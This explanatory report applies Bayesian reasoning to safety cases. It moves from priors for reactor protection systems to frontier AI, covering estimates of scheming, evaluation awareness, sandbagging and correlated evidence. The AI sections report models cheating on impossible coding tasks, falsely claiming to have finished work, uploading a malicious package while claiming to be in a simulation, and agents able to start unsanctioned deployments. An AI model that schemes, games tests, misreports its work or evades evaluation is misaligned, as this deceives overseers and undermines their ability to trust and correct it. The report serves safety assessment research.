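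Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, try to calculate how much this kind of doubt weakens evidence. In their example, a reader gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true. A study finds supporting evidence 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A reader who knows these figures raises the 10% to 90% after a positive result. Another reader can't see how the researchers reached the result, considers every false-positive rate from 1% to 100% equally likely, and ends up at 22% on average. Exploratory studies are also more persuasive when the reader knows the false-positive rate. If the rate is 20%, a reader who knows it reaches 31%, while one who knows only that it is at least 20% reaches 15%.

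Peikert and colleagues conclude that registration persuades readers by reducing their uncertainty about the procedure. Their numbers support a slightly different conclusion. The uncertain reader in the first example expects a false-positive rate of about 50%. A reader who was certain of that rate would end up at 15%, even lower than the uncertain reader's 22%. So the study is less persuasive because readers suspect it was easy to pass, and registration helps if it shows that the study was harder to pass than they feared. If the record shows an easy test, it confirms their suspicion.

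### Whether anyone may change a prior

Statisticians disagree about whether a prior should be open to revision. The philosopher Deborah Mayo collected some of their views in a blog post, *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (Mayo, 2015). Dennis Lindley, a committed subjectivist, was willing to modify a prior that led to an unacceptable posterior. David Cox saw nothing inherently inconsistent in revising a prior, but warned that even very surprising effects can be made to seem plausible in retrospect. Stephen Senn took the strictest view, that a prior is wrong if any possible result would make you want to change it, even if the actual result does not.

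In the comments, Andrew Gelman defended revision. He treats the whole model, including the likelihood, as a placeholder and improves it when its conclusions don't make sense. Senn replied that when the conclusions look fine, the statistician keeps the placeholder and reports the posterior as if no result could have led to a different prior, which makes the inference too strong. An owner with a clean log is in this situation, because nobody re-examines a Beta(1, 2000) prior after it has given 95%.

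I. J. Good's remedy was to imagine the possible results in advance and choose a prior that one could accept whatever happened. He conceded that real results might still justify a change. For the protection system, the exercise takes a few minutes:

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Confidence under Beta(1, 2000) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 35% |

If the engineers see this table and say they would have almost no confidence left in the system after two failures, Beta(1, 2000) doesn't describe their beliefs, and they should correct it before testing. If they accept the table and the owner registers it with the prior, they will find it harder to claim after a failure that the prior was wrong all along.

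Mayo also asks whether a Bayesian who changes a prior would have to report it. A registered plan settles this, because readers can compare the two versions. It also protects an honest owner who has to correct a typo.

### Plans that allow changes

Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, use a lottery to show why timing sometimes matters. If Joe says the lottery was rigged for Mary only after she wins, he sounds envious. If he says so before the draw and she wins, he probably knows something. If a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses, it makes no difference whether somebody called it fair before or after, because everyone already understands how coins work. A correct prediction counts for more when it suggests that the person making it knew something others didn't.

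By this standard, an owner earns little credit for correctly predicting a clean log, because even a system exactly at the bound often produces one. Registering the prior guards against later tampering, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the owner knew much about the system.

Hitzig and Stegenga offer only a modest defence of plans. Evidence supports a hypothesis when the evidence is more probable given the hypothesis than it would otherwise be. A plan makes a positive finding less probable overall, since researchers can't keep searching until something turns up, and this makes the finding stronger evidence. But a plan can also stop researchers from noticing a real effect they hadn't thought to look for. If the hypothesis is true, the plan is worthwhile when the gain in strength outweighs the risk of missing an effect. If the hypothesis is false, the condition reverses. A regulator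 can't apply this condition directly, because the regulator is still trying to find out whether the hypothesis is true.

Their practical advice, which is to use flexible plans with a dated paper trail, is more useful. They cite a study of a programme to make local institutions in Sierra Leone more democratic. The economists who ran it listed three hypotheses before the programme began in 2005, added eight in 2009 before analysing the data, and added a twelfth while writing the article. They told readers which hypotheses they had added at each stage. An owner who registers Beta(1, 2000) and later moves to Beta(1, 900) can likewise disclose both priors and when each was set, so that a reviewer can see how far the prior moved and ask why. Hitzig and Stegenga leave open what happens when researchers write plans mainly to look transparent.

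### Plans hacked in advance

The backward calculation that gave b = 1,995 requires only the expectation of a clean log, not any data. The owner of the protection system can therefore register Beta(1, 1995) on Monday and start testing on Tuesday. The registration date is then genuine and the log did not influence the prior, but the owner still chose the prior to reach a particular conclusion.

Maziarz calls this pre-hacking. A drug company might enrol only the patients most likely to benefit, or compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates the side effects, which would make the drug look less impressive. Either choice can be part of a flawless registered plan. Similarly, a test plan for a protection system can be registered in advance but contain only easy demands.

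Maziarz's main argument concerns competition between research teams, who register different designs in the hope of contradicting the published literature. That hardly applies to a safety case with a single owner. But pre-hacking only requires being able to foresee how a choice will affect the result. With a clean log, the owner can calculate this in a spreadsheet, whereas in psychology foreseeing it takes experience and some luck.

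Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. Maziarz cites one review in which only 1 of 27 registered studies reported all its deviations, and another in which about half of registered psychology experiments left out at least one hypothesis they had listed. A record made in advance is therefore of limited use unless somebody compares it with the final safety case. A study of randomised experiments in economics found that registration reduced p-hacking when it included a sufficiently detailed analysis plan.

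### How often the rule would accept a bad system

A reviewer can expose a pre-hacked plan by calculating its operating characteristics, which are how often it would accept or reject systems with a given true failure probability p. Under the Beta(1, 2000) prior, the plan accepts a system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure, which happens with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the uniform prior, the system must pass 2,994 tests without a failure.

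| True failure probability | Accepted under Beta(1, 2000), 1,000 tests | Accepted under the uniform prior, 2,994 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 74% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 14% | 0.2% |

Both rules nominally give 95% confidence, but the rule based on Beta(1, 2000) accepts a system exactly at the bound 37% of the time and one that fails twice as often 14% of the time. The stricter rule, however, rejects a quarter of the systems that fail only once in 10,000 demands.

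These percentages depend only on the tests and the number of failures allowed, so they are the same whether the owner has excellent evidence for Beta(1, 2000) or chose it by working backwards from 95%. They show how much the decision relies on the prior, but the regulator still has to ask whether the evidence supports that prior.

Many Bayesians object to judging a prior this way. The 37% is the chance of accepting a system that is exactly at the bound, whereas a regulator wants to know how likely an accepted system is to violate it. Suppose 1,000 systems really vary as Beta(1, 2000) describes. About 135 of them violate the bound. After testing, the regulator accepts 667 systems, of which 33 violate the bound, which is the expected 5%.

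Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports a similar objection from the biostatistician Frank Harrell, who thinks that tying Bayesian decisions to classical error rates causes confusion. Ji calls the exact effect of doing so unclear, but it is easy to work out for a clean log. Allowing at most a 5% chance of accepting a system whose failure rate is at the bound brings back the classical requirement of 2,995 clean tests, whatever the prior. Under Beta(1, 2000), this means raising the threshold from 95% to 99.3%, and the owner's earlier evidence then saves no tests.

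But the 5% depends on the prior being right. If the 1,000 systems instead follow Beta(1, 500), the regulator accepts 333, of which 74 (22%) violate the bound. The 37% error rate is the same in both cases. A regulator who is unsure about the prior therefore has good reason to look at the error rate, though a fixed limit of 5% would exclude sound evidence as well as invented evidence. It seems more sensible to treat a high error rate as a reason to demand a stronger justification for the prior.

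### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has to settle these questions for real products. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out what the agency expects of companies that rely on such analyses. FDA announced this non-binding draft on 12 January 2026, invited comments until 13 March, and may change the recommendations in a final version.

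Most of what it recommends has a direct equivalent for the protection system:

| What FDA recommends to drug companies | What the protection system's owner could do |
|---|---|
| Specify and justify the full prior in the trial protocol | Register Beta(1, 2000) with the evidence that is worth 2,000 clean tests |
| Set the criteria for choosing sources before searching for them | Define "comparable system" before looking up failure records |
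| Describe excluded sources and explain why | List the suppliers and earlier versions left out |
| Justify how far the prior discounts old data | Explain why old tests count in full |
| Report how much information the prior contributes | Set 2,000 imaginary tests beside 1,000 real ones |
| Assess the design under pessimistic assumptions too | Calculate how often systems at and above the bound would pass |
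| Report results under other reasonable priors | Show the confidence for smaller values of b and for the uniform prior |
| Supply the code and explain deviations from the planned computation | Do the same, and publish the original plan |

The rules about sources do the most to prevent pre-hacking. An owner who must define comparable systems before seeing their records, and then explain every exclusion, can't simply pick the number 1,995 and look for evidence to match. FDA suggests that it can help to decide how much to borrow from an earlier trial before that trial's results are known.

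FDA also warns against priors that decide the result by themselves. When a company tests a drug in children, the adult results may be so strong that, unless they are discounted, they would meet the success criterion before any child enters the trial. A reviewer of the protection system can likewise check whether the prior would pass the system before its first test. Beta(1, 2995) would, and Beta(1, 2000) starts at 86%.

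FDA allows two approaches to error rates. A company can choose its posterior threshold so that a trial of an ineffective drug succeeds at most 2.5% of the time, which FDA considers suitable for some complex designs and for priors that carry no outside information. If the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, the company and FDA can instead agree to interpret the posterior probability directly as the probability that the drug works. A posterior probability of 98% then means a 2% probability that the drug doesn't work, and they must decide whether that is low enough.

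FDA advises against using the error rate to measure how much a prior contributes. The error rate is calculated by assuming that the drug has no effect, which FDA considers inconsistent with a prior that assumes it has one. FDA adds that some methods borrow less from the old data when the new data conflict with them, which limits the harm. This safeguard doesn't help in the protection system's case, because a clean log never conflicts with an optimistic prior.

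For trials that don't follow the 2.5% rule, the FDA wants companies to test the design under several "design priors", which describe how drugs' true effectiveness might vary. The "analysis prior" is the one used in the final calculation. The company then works out how often a declared success would be correct. In the example above, with Beta(1, 2000) as the analysis prior and Beta(1, 500) as the design prior, 78% of acceptances were correct. This is the same as the posterior confidence under Beta(1, 500) after 1,000 clean tests. When a rule accepts only a clean log, this check repeats the sensitivity analysis, so the classical error rates add more information.

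### What is different about safety cases

A drug usually stays the same throughout a trial, but engineers change software, often because a test has failed. If they repair a fault after test 600, the registered prior describes a system that no longer exists. The amendment rules should therefore specify in advance how a change affects the prior and the test count. For example, the plan could halve b to 1,000 and restart the count after any change to the program. The owner would then need 1,995 clean tests of the new version, and could not argue after the repair that the change was too small to matter.

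Software tests are also much easier to repeat than clinical trials. The 1,000 tests take 17 hours at one a minute, so an owner can rehearse them privately and register a prior once the log looks good. An owner can also register an honest plan, see a failure, and start again without reporting it. A system exactly at the bound has a 90% chance of producing at least one clean log in five attempts, and a system with twice that failure rate has a 52% chance. Registering the prior doesn't prevent either practice. The owner would also have to register every test campaign before it starts and report every result, including those from rehearsals. It would be safer still if the regulator or an independent laboratory drew the tests and kept the log.

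### Making it unprofitable to apply

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for a regulator to benefit from a company's private beliefs without asking for them. The company pays C to run a trial and earns R if the regulator approves the product. It knows more about the product than the regulator does, and it applies only if it expects at least to break even. The regulator chooses τ, the maximum probability that an ineffective product passes.

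The argument takes three steps:

1. The company applies only if R × P(approval) is at least C, so P(approval) is at least C/R.
2. An ineffective product passes with probability at most τ, so the probability that the product is both ineffective and approved is at most τ.
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives P(ineffective, given approval) ≤ τR/C.

These probabilities are based on the company's private prior, which the regulator never sees. If a trial costs 1 and approval earns 100, a company with a worthless product will not run a trial as long as τ is below 1%. At τ = 0.25%, at most a quarter of approvals go to ineffective products.

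Bates and colleagues apply this to the FDA's usual requirement of two successful trials, which an ineffective drug would pass 0.0625% of the time. They assume the trials cost $50 million. If approval is worth $1 billion to the company, at most 1.25% of approvals would be mistakes. If it is worth $100 billion, a company could expect to gain about $13 million by testing a drug it knew to be useless. They conclude that the standard should be looser for ordinary drugs and stricter for extremely profitable ones. Their model leaves out lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, which would also discourage bad applications.

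For the protection system, τ is the chance that a system at the bound passes every test. Suppose approval is worth ten times the cost of applying, and the regulator wants at most 5% of accepted systems to violate the bound. Then τ must be 0.5%, which takes about 5,300 clean tests. If approval is worth 10,000 times the cost of applying, the regulator needs about 12,200 clean tests, which take eight and a half days at one a minute. With only 1,000 tests, τ is 37%, and the method guarantees nothing unless applying costs more than 37% of what approval is worth.

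This approach avoids several of the problems with registered priors. The owner doesn't have to state a prior, so they can't hack one. Private rehearsals do no harm if the official tests are new, because they only help the owner decide whether to apply. Repeated attempts are unprofitable as long as each one costs C.

However, the method only deters owners who expect to fail. The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe, and owners like that would apply confidently. Bates and colleagues prove a version of their result for companies with mistaken beliefs, but it assumes that the companies as a group don't lose money. That assumption is plausible for an industry that tests hundreds of drugs, but a firm that builds one reactor protection system in a decade has little chance to learn from its losses.

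The regulator must also know C and R. Money already spent on building the reactor doesn't count towards C, because the owner can't recover it by not applying. R is enormous if the reactor is finished and needs only this approval. The regulator could raise C with a fee, or with a deposit that the owner loses if a test fails. A deposit would give the owner a strong reason to hide failures, so the regulator would have to run the tests itself.

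## Priors in safety arguments about frontier AI

A regulator who distrusts the owner of a protection system can rerun the tests, and a failure is visible when it happens. Safety arguments about the most capable AI models often concern whether a model has goals that it hides from its developer, which is harder to observe.

Suppose an AI model gets through 1,000 test scenarios without misbehaving. With a uniform prior, the formula for the protection system gives 63% confidence that the model misbehaves in at most 1 scenario in 1,000. But the formula assumes that failures occur at random, and as often in use as in testing. A model with hidden goals could behave well in every test and wait for an opportunity that matters, so a perfect test record would be much weaker evidence of safety for the model than for a reactor's protection system.

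### The probability that a model is scheming

An AI model is misaligned if its objectives differ from the ones its developers intended. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, say that a model is scheming if it pursues such objectives covertly and strategically. They split the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(outcome, if it schemes)

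The risk that a model does serious harm by scheming is the probability that it is capable of scheming, times the probability that it schemes if capable, times the probability that it does serious harm if it schemes. With made-up values of 50%, 5% and 10%, the risk is 0.25%. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of scheming, or that monitoring would stop a scheming model from doing serious harm. To argue that a capable model won't scheme, the developer can claim that the training process is unlikely to produce a schemer, or that evaluators would catch one before deployment. These two claims correspond roughly to a prior and an update. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought the science was too immature for either claim to serve as the main argument.

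In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly seek a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, given the evidence. Their definition of scheming excludes isolated misbehaviour, which matters a great deal for the prior. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. If one such act were enough to make a model misaligned, this finding would already show that the model was misaligned, and no prior would be needed.

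Analysts can base the prior for a pump or a diesel generator on failure records from other plants. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment research has no such base rates and no well-defined failure modes. Bowkis and colleagues note that developers also can't safely put a model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does.

Even a long list of earlier models would not solve the problem. Suppose a developer has released ten models and found no scheming in any of them. If all ten were free of scheming and the next model resembled them, a uniform prior on the share of models that scheme would give the next one a 1 in 12 (about 8%) chance of scheming. But a successful schemer would look the same as a model without hidden goals, so the developer doesn't know that the ten were free of scheming.

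### Prior expectations and an assessment

The developer of the Claude models comes close to a Bayesian argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The part on sabotage by AI models makes four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model:

1. Prior expectations favour the model, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers find it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for study.
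2. An alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
3. The model was unable to undermine that assessment.
4. The model has limited abilities to reason in ways humans can't read and to act on its own over long tasks.

In Bayesian terms, the prior expectations are the prior and the assessment supplies the data. The claim that the model could not undermine the assessment concerns the likelihood, since it bears on how probable a clean result would be if the model were misaligned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also lists background expectations and experience with earlier models as evidence.

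Experience with earlier models is useful only if the new one resembles them. An appendix to the February report relies on Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with its predecessors. Two months later, Anthropic was assessing Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equivalent to several release cycles. A prior for Mythos Preview based on the older models would need some discount, but there are no data to determine how large it should be.

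If researchers struggle to create misaligned models on purpose, training may be less likely to create one by accident, which supports a low prior on misalignment. But the same difficulty leaves evaluators with few realistic examples for testing whether their assessment would catch a misaligned model.

### What a clean assessment does to the prior

Let π be the prior probability that the model is misaligned and d the detection rate, the chance that the assessment catches a misaligned model. Assume that an aligned model always passes. After a clean assessment,

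P(misaligned) = π(1 − d) ÷ [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

For a prior of 5% and a detection rate of 50%, this is 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.95), or 2.6%.

| Prior | Catches 10% | Catches 50% | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

A clean assessment multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − d, where d is the share of misaligned models the assessment would catch. If it would catch half of them, a pass only halves the odds. If one person starts at a 30% probability of misalignment and another at 5%, their odds differ by a factor of about eight, and that factor stays the same after any clean assessment whose detection rate they agree on.

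People may disagree about d, the probability that an assessment detects a misaligned model. For a reactor, the chance that a bad system passes 1,000 independent tests follows from arithmetic once somebody names a failure probability, whereas d has to be estimated from evidence. Evaluators can test their methods on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose they catch ten out of ten. With a uniform prior on d, a misaligned model of the same kind would still have a 1 in 12 chance of escaping detection, and a clean assessment would lower a 5% prior probability of misalignment to about 0.4%. To reach an expected detection rate of 99%, they would have to catch 98 out of 98. Bowkis and colleagues add that somebody must then judge how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the real model, and they think people get this kind of judgement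 systematically wrong.

The table also assumes one attempt. A developer who finds a problem will probably retrain the model and assess it again. Suppose the detection rate is 50% and, in the worst case, retraining never removes the hidden goals. A misaligned model then has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so a pass lowers a 5% prior only to 4.9%. A pass is even weaker evidence if retraining teaches the model to satisfy the assessment. A reader needs to know about every attempt, as with private rehearsals of a reactor test.

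### Models that recognise tests

A misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Suppose an assessment would catch 90% of misaligned models that mistake it for real use, but a misaligned model recognises the test half the time and then always behaves well. The detection rate drops to 45%, and a clean result lowers a 5% prior probability of misalignment to 2.8% instead of 0.5%. If the model recognises the test 80% of the time, the detection rate is 18% and the posterior is 4.1%.

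The evidence on how well models recognise tests is contested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 found signs of it, including models that recognised evaluations. According to the review, however, a model may recognise a public benchmark because it has memorised it. Other studies found little awareness, and the review rates situational awareness "weakly implausible" overall.

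That objection matters for whether a model understands itself, but it has little bearing on d. A misaligned model that behaves well because it has memorised the benchmark escapes detection just as surely as one that works out it is being tested. The studies are also old for this field, and their qualitative conclusions don't provide a rate for the formula.

A more recent incident shows how hard such a rate would be to measure. In Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. But it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic found its actions consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the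 model still took offensive actions. An evaluator who estimates how often models recognise tests by counting such statements could get a rate that is too low or too high, because a model may recognise a test without saying so or claim to be in a test when it isn't.

Evaluators can reveal to a model that it is being tested without noticing they have done so. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which the model under test can read. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and that reviewers may miss similar mistakes because these don't resemble human errors.

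Navaie warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This requires schemers to pass more often than aligned models, which is impossible if aligned models always pass but possible if they sometimes slip and schemers take more care. Suppose 80% of aligned models pass and 99% of schemers do. A pass then raises a 5% prior probability of scheming to 6.1%. An evaluator who sees an unusually spotless record should consider this possibility, but to act on it they would need some idea of how often aligned models slip.

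Some misaligned models would pass a black-box test, in which evaluators look only at a model's inputs and outputs, however good the questions were. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that such tests can't distinguish models that stay aligned after further training from models that turn harmful after a single training step. The proof shows that these fragile models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Still, evaluators who give them a prior probability of 1% can't bring their estimate of the risk below 1% with black-box tests alone.

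### Evidence that fails together

Developers rely on more than one test. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But they may all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten are much weaker evidence.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each paper had a 50% chance of exposing a scheming model, and all ten came out clean. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would get through all of them with probability 1/1,024, and a 5% prior falls to about 1 in 19,500. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper would have come out clean anyway. A scheming model then gets through with probability

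0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101,

and the 5% prior falls only to 0.5%, about a hundred times the first answer. Ten more papers based on the same theory would change almost nothing, just as more clean tests stopped helping an assessor who doubted that the tests were independent. Evidence for the theory would help far more.

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of shared error: research agents share weights, training data and reward signals; human reviewers share biases; and research projects share methods and assumptions. These dependencies can be hard to find, because errors in a group of papers can be jointly dependent even when no two of them are correlated. They can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

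Several researchers have proposed some form of letting each generation of AI agents assess the next. A major worry is that the agents could produce much more evidence than people do, with more unnoticed overlap. One remedy is to map the dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which pieces of evidence influence one another. Another is to let an agent pick a few key papers, but then the assessment depends on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Forecasters and writers of safety cases also have to combine correlated judgements, but learning from a mistake is more dangerous with AI, because developers might discover an overconfident assessment only after they have deployed the model.

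### How reviewers weighed Google DeepMind's case

A safety case can avoid a prior about misalignment by arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Google DeepMind published such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It argues that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did too badly in tests to have either.

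*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) asks how strongly those tests support the case. It uses ideas from confirmation theory, where one measure of how well evidence E supports a claim C is the likelihood ratio, P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C). Like a Bayes factor, this ratio multiplies the prior odds of C, so a ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1.

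The reviewers published no ratios. They considered the likelihoods too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another, and they thought the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. They used five verbal grades instead, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
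| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The safety argument depends on the last row. Barrett and colleagues found the stealth tests most informative where the model had to hide evidence of its actions or get past a monitoring system. They gave less weight to a test of long-term strategic rule-breaking, because a model that plans badly would fail it even if it was stealthy.

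The tests of situational awareness show how treating similar tasks as independent evidence can inflate confidence. In nine of the eleven tasks, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish unless it changed a configuration file. If each task had a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying all eleven ratios would turn even odds into 99.95% confidence that the model lacks the ability. If the nine similar tasks were counted as one, only three ratios would be multiplied, and the confidence would be 89%.

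A capable model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues object that the safety case neither rules this out nor presents a sensitivity analysis. In a simple analysis, suppose a model without the ability always fails, and a model with it fails 10% of the time when it tries. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which turns even odds into 91% confidence that the model lacks the ability. If there is a 50% chance that a capable model would sandbag, it fails 55% of the time. The ratio drops to 1.8 and the confidence to 65%.

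They also criticize the theory behind the tests. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. A model with enough access might do similar damage even if it had none of the abilities the tests looked for.

The reviewers applied a demanding standard, judging the case as if it supported a decision to deploy, though they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to guard against confirmation bias. But their criticism of the nine similar tasks holds under any standard. The two people who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that the grades were not directly useful.

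### What developers report

Anthropic has published its overall conclusions about risk in words:

| Report | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned autonomous actions that contribute to catastrophe | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
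| February 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes situations | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the last from *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). According to Axios, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

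A reader can't tell from this whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. The February report quantifies the harm that worries Anthropic most as an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but the summary doesn't state the baseline likelihood. The report has a section on whether sandbagging could distort the assessment, but none on how the ratings would change under a different prior.

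Developers do publish many figures for how often a model misbehaves in a particular test. Besides the 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Using these frequencies to estimate the probability that a model is scheming requires estimates of how often an aligned model and a scheming model would each behave that way.

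Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, cite documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and conclude that public estimates of AI risk mostly measure what models can do. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate but doesn't measure how likely or how severe harm would be. Google DeepMind's inability case has the same gap. It lists its remaining weaknesses, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, object that it neither quantifies the risk they leave nor explains why that risk is acceptable. They also note that developers don't currently offer safety cases that companies building on their models could use as components of their own.

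METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR (2026) also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Weeks of deployment without a visible incident provide evidence that wasn't available before release, but it is weaker than it may seem. If a misaligned model had a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in those weeks, seeing none lowers a 5% prior probability of misalignment to about 4%. A patient schemer would have caused no incident, so the quiet period is not evidence against one.

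In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of the risk as "very low". This doesn't mean that the risk is higher. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

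This can be consistent with "very low" because the two statements concern different events. METR's finding is about whether agents had the ability and motive to start such a deployment. Anthropic's rating also includes the chance that misbehaviour leads to a catastrophe. For example, if the probabilities were 50% for ability, 20% for motive and 0.1% for catastrophe, the statements could both be true, and the overall risk would be 1 in 10,000. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would get 1 in 100. If both organisations had published figures for each factor, readers could see whether they disagree.

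Independent checks remain rare in the research that these reports draw on. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is small enough that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

### The dispute over numbers

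Touzet and colleagues want developers to estimate risk quantitatively wherever they can. An analyst would lay out the steps from a hazard to a harm, estimate the probability of each step and how the steps depend on one another, and update the estimates after tests and incidents. They suggest one arrangement in which independent experts would audit the model and a regulator would compare the result with a preset limit. They point to nuclear power and aviation, which combine such estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, but concede that nobody can yet give such guarantees for AI models.

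The usual objection to quantifying these arguments is that the numbers would be wrong. Balesni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current methods would very likely produce miscalibrated probabilities, though they still found it helpful to divide the risk into factors. Navaie admires aviation's limit on catastrophic failures but doubts that any specific limit makes sense for alignment. Even Henry Papadatos, who joined Touzet in arguing for quantification, helped plan a review of Google DeepMind's safety case in which the reviewers chose not to print likelihood ratios.

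These are good reasons to distrust a figure such as 0.5%, but they apply equally to "very low". An evaluator who writes "very low" has also judged a probability, but hasn't given a number that others could check. Words do have the advantage that nobody will mistake them for measurements.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the more fundamental objection that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in AI risk. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so you can be 1/6 certain of rolling one. The three unseen sides might also have stars, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen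 has a star.

In Lohn's method, an expert states three quantities that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calls C Belief and C + I Plausibility. The corresponding probability is C ÷ (C + N).

Two evaluators can assign the same 5% probability to misalignment while differing greatly in how much they know. One might have C = 0.05, N = 0.95 and no ignorance (I = 0), while the other has C = 0.0005, N = 0.0095 and I = 0.99. The Plausibility of misalignment is 5% for the first evaluator and 99% for the second, because the second knows almost nothing. A regulator might reasonably make a decision based on the first evaluator's estimate but demand more tests from the second.

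Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study in which one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief of 0.05% if the more worried group had much less evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this describes the actual groups, because their arguments suggest that they weighed the case for catastrophe differently.

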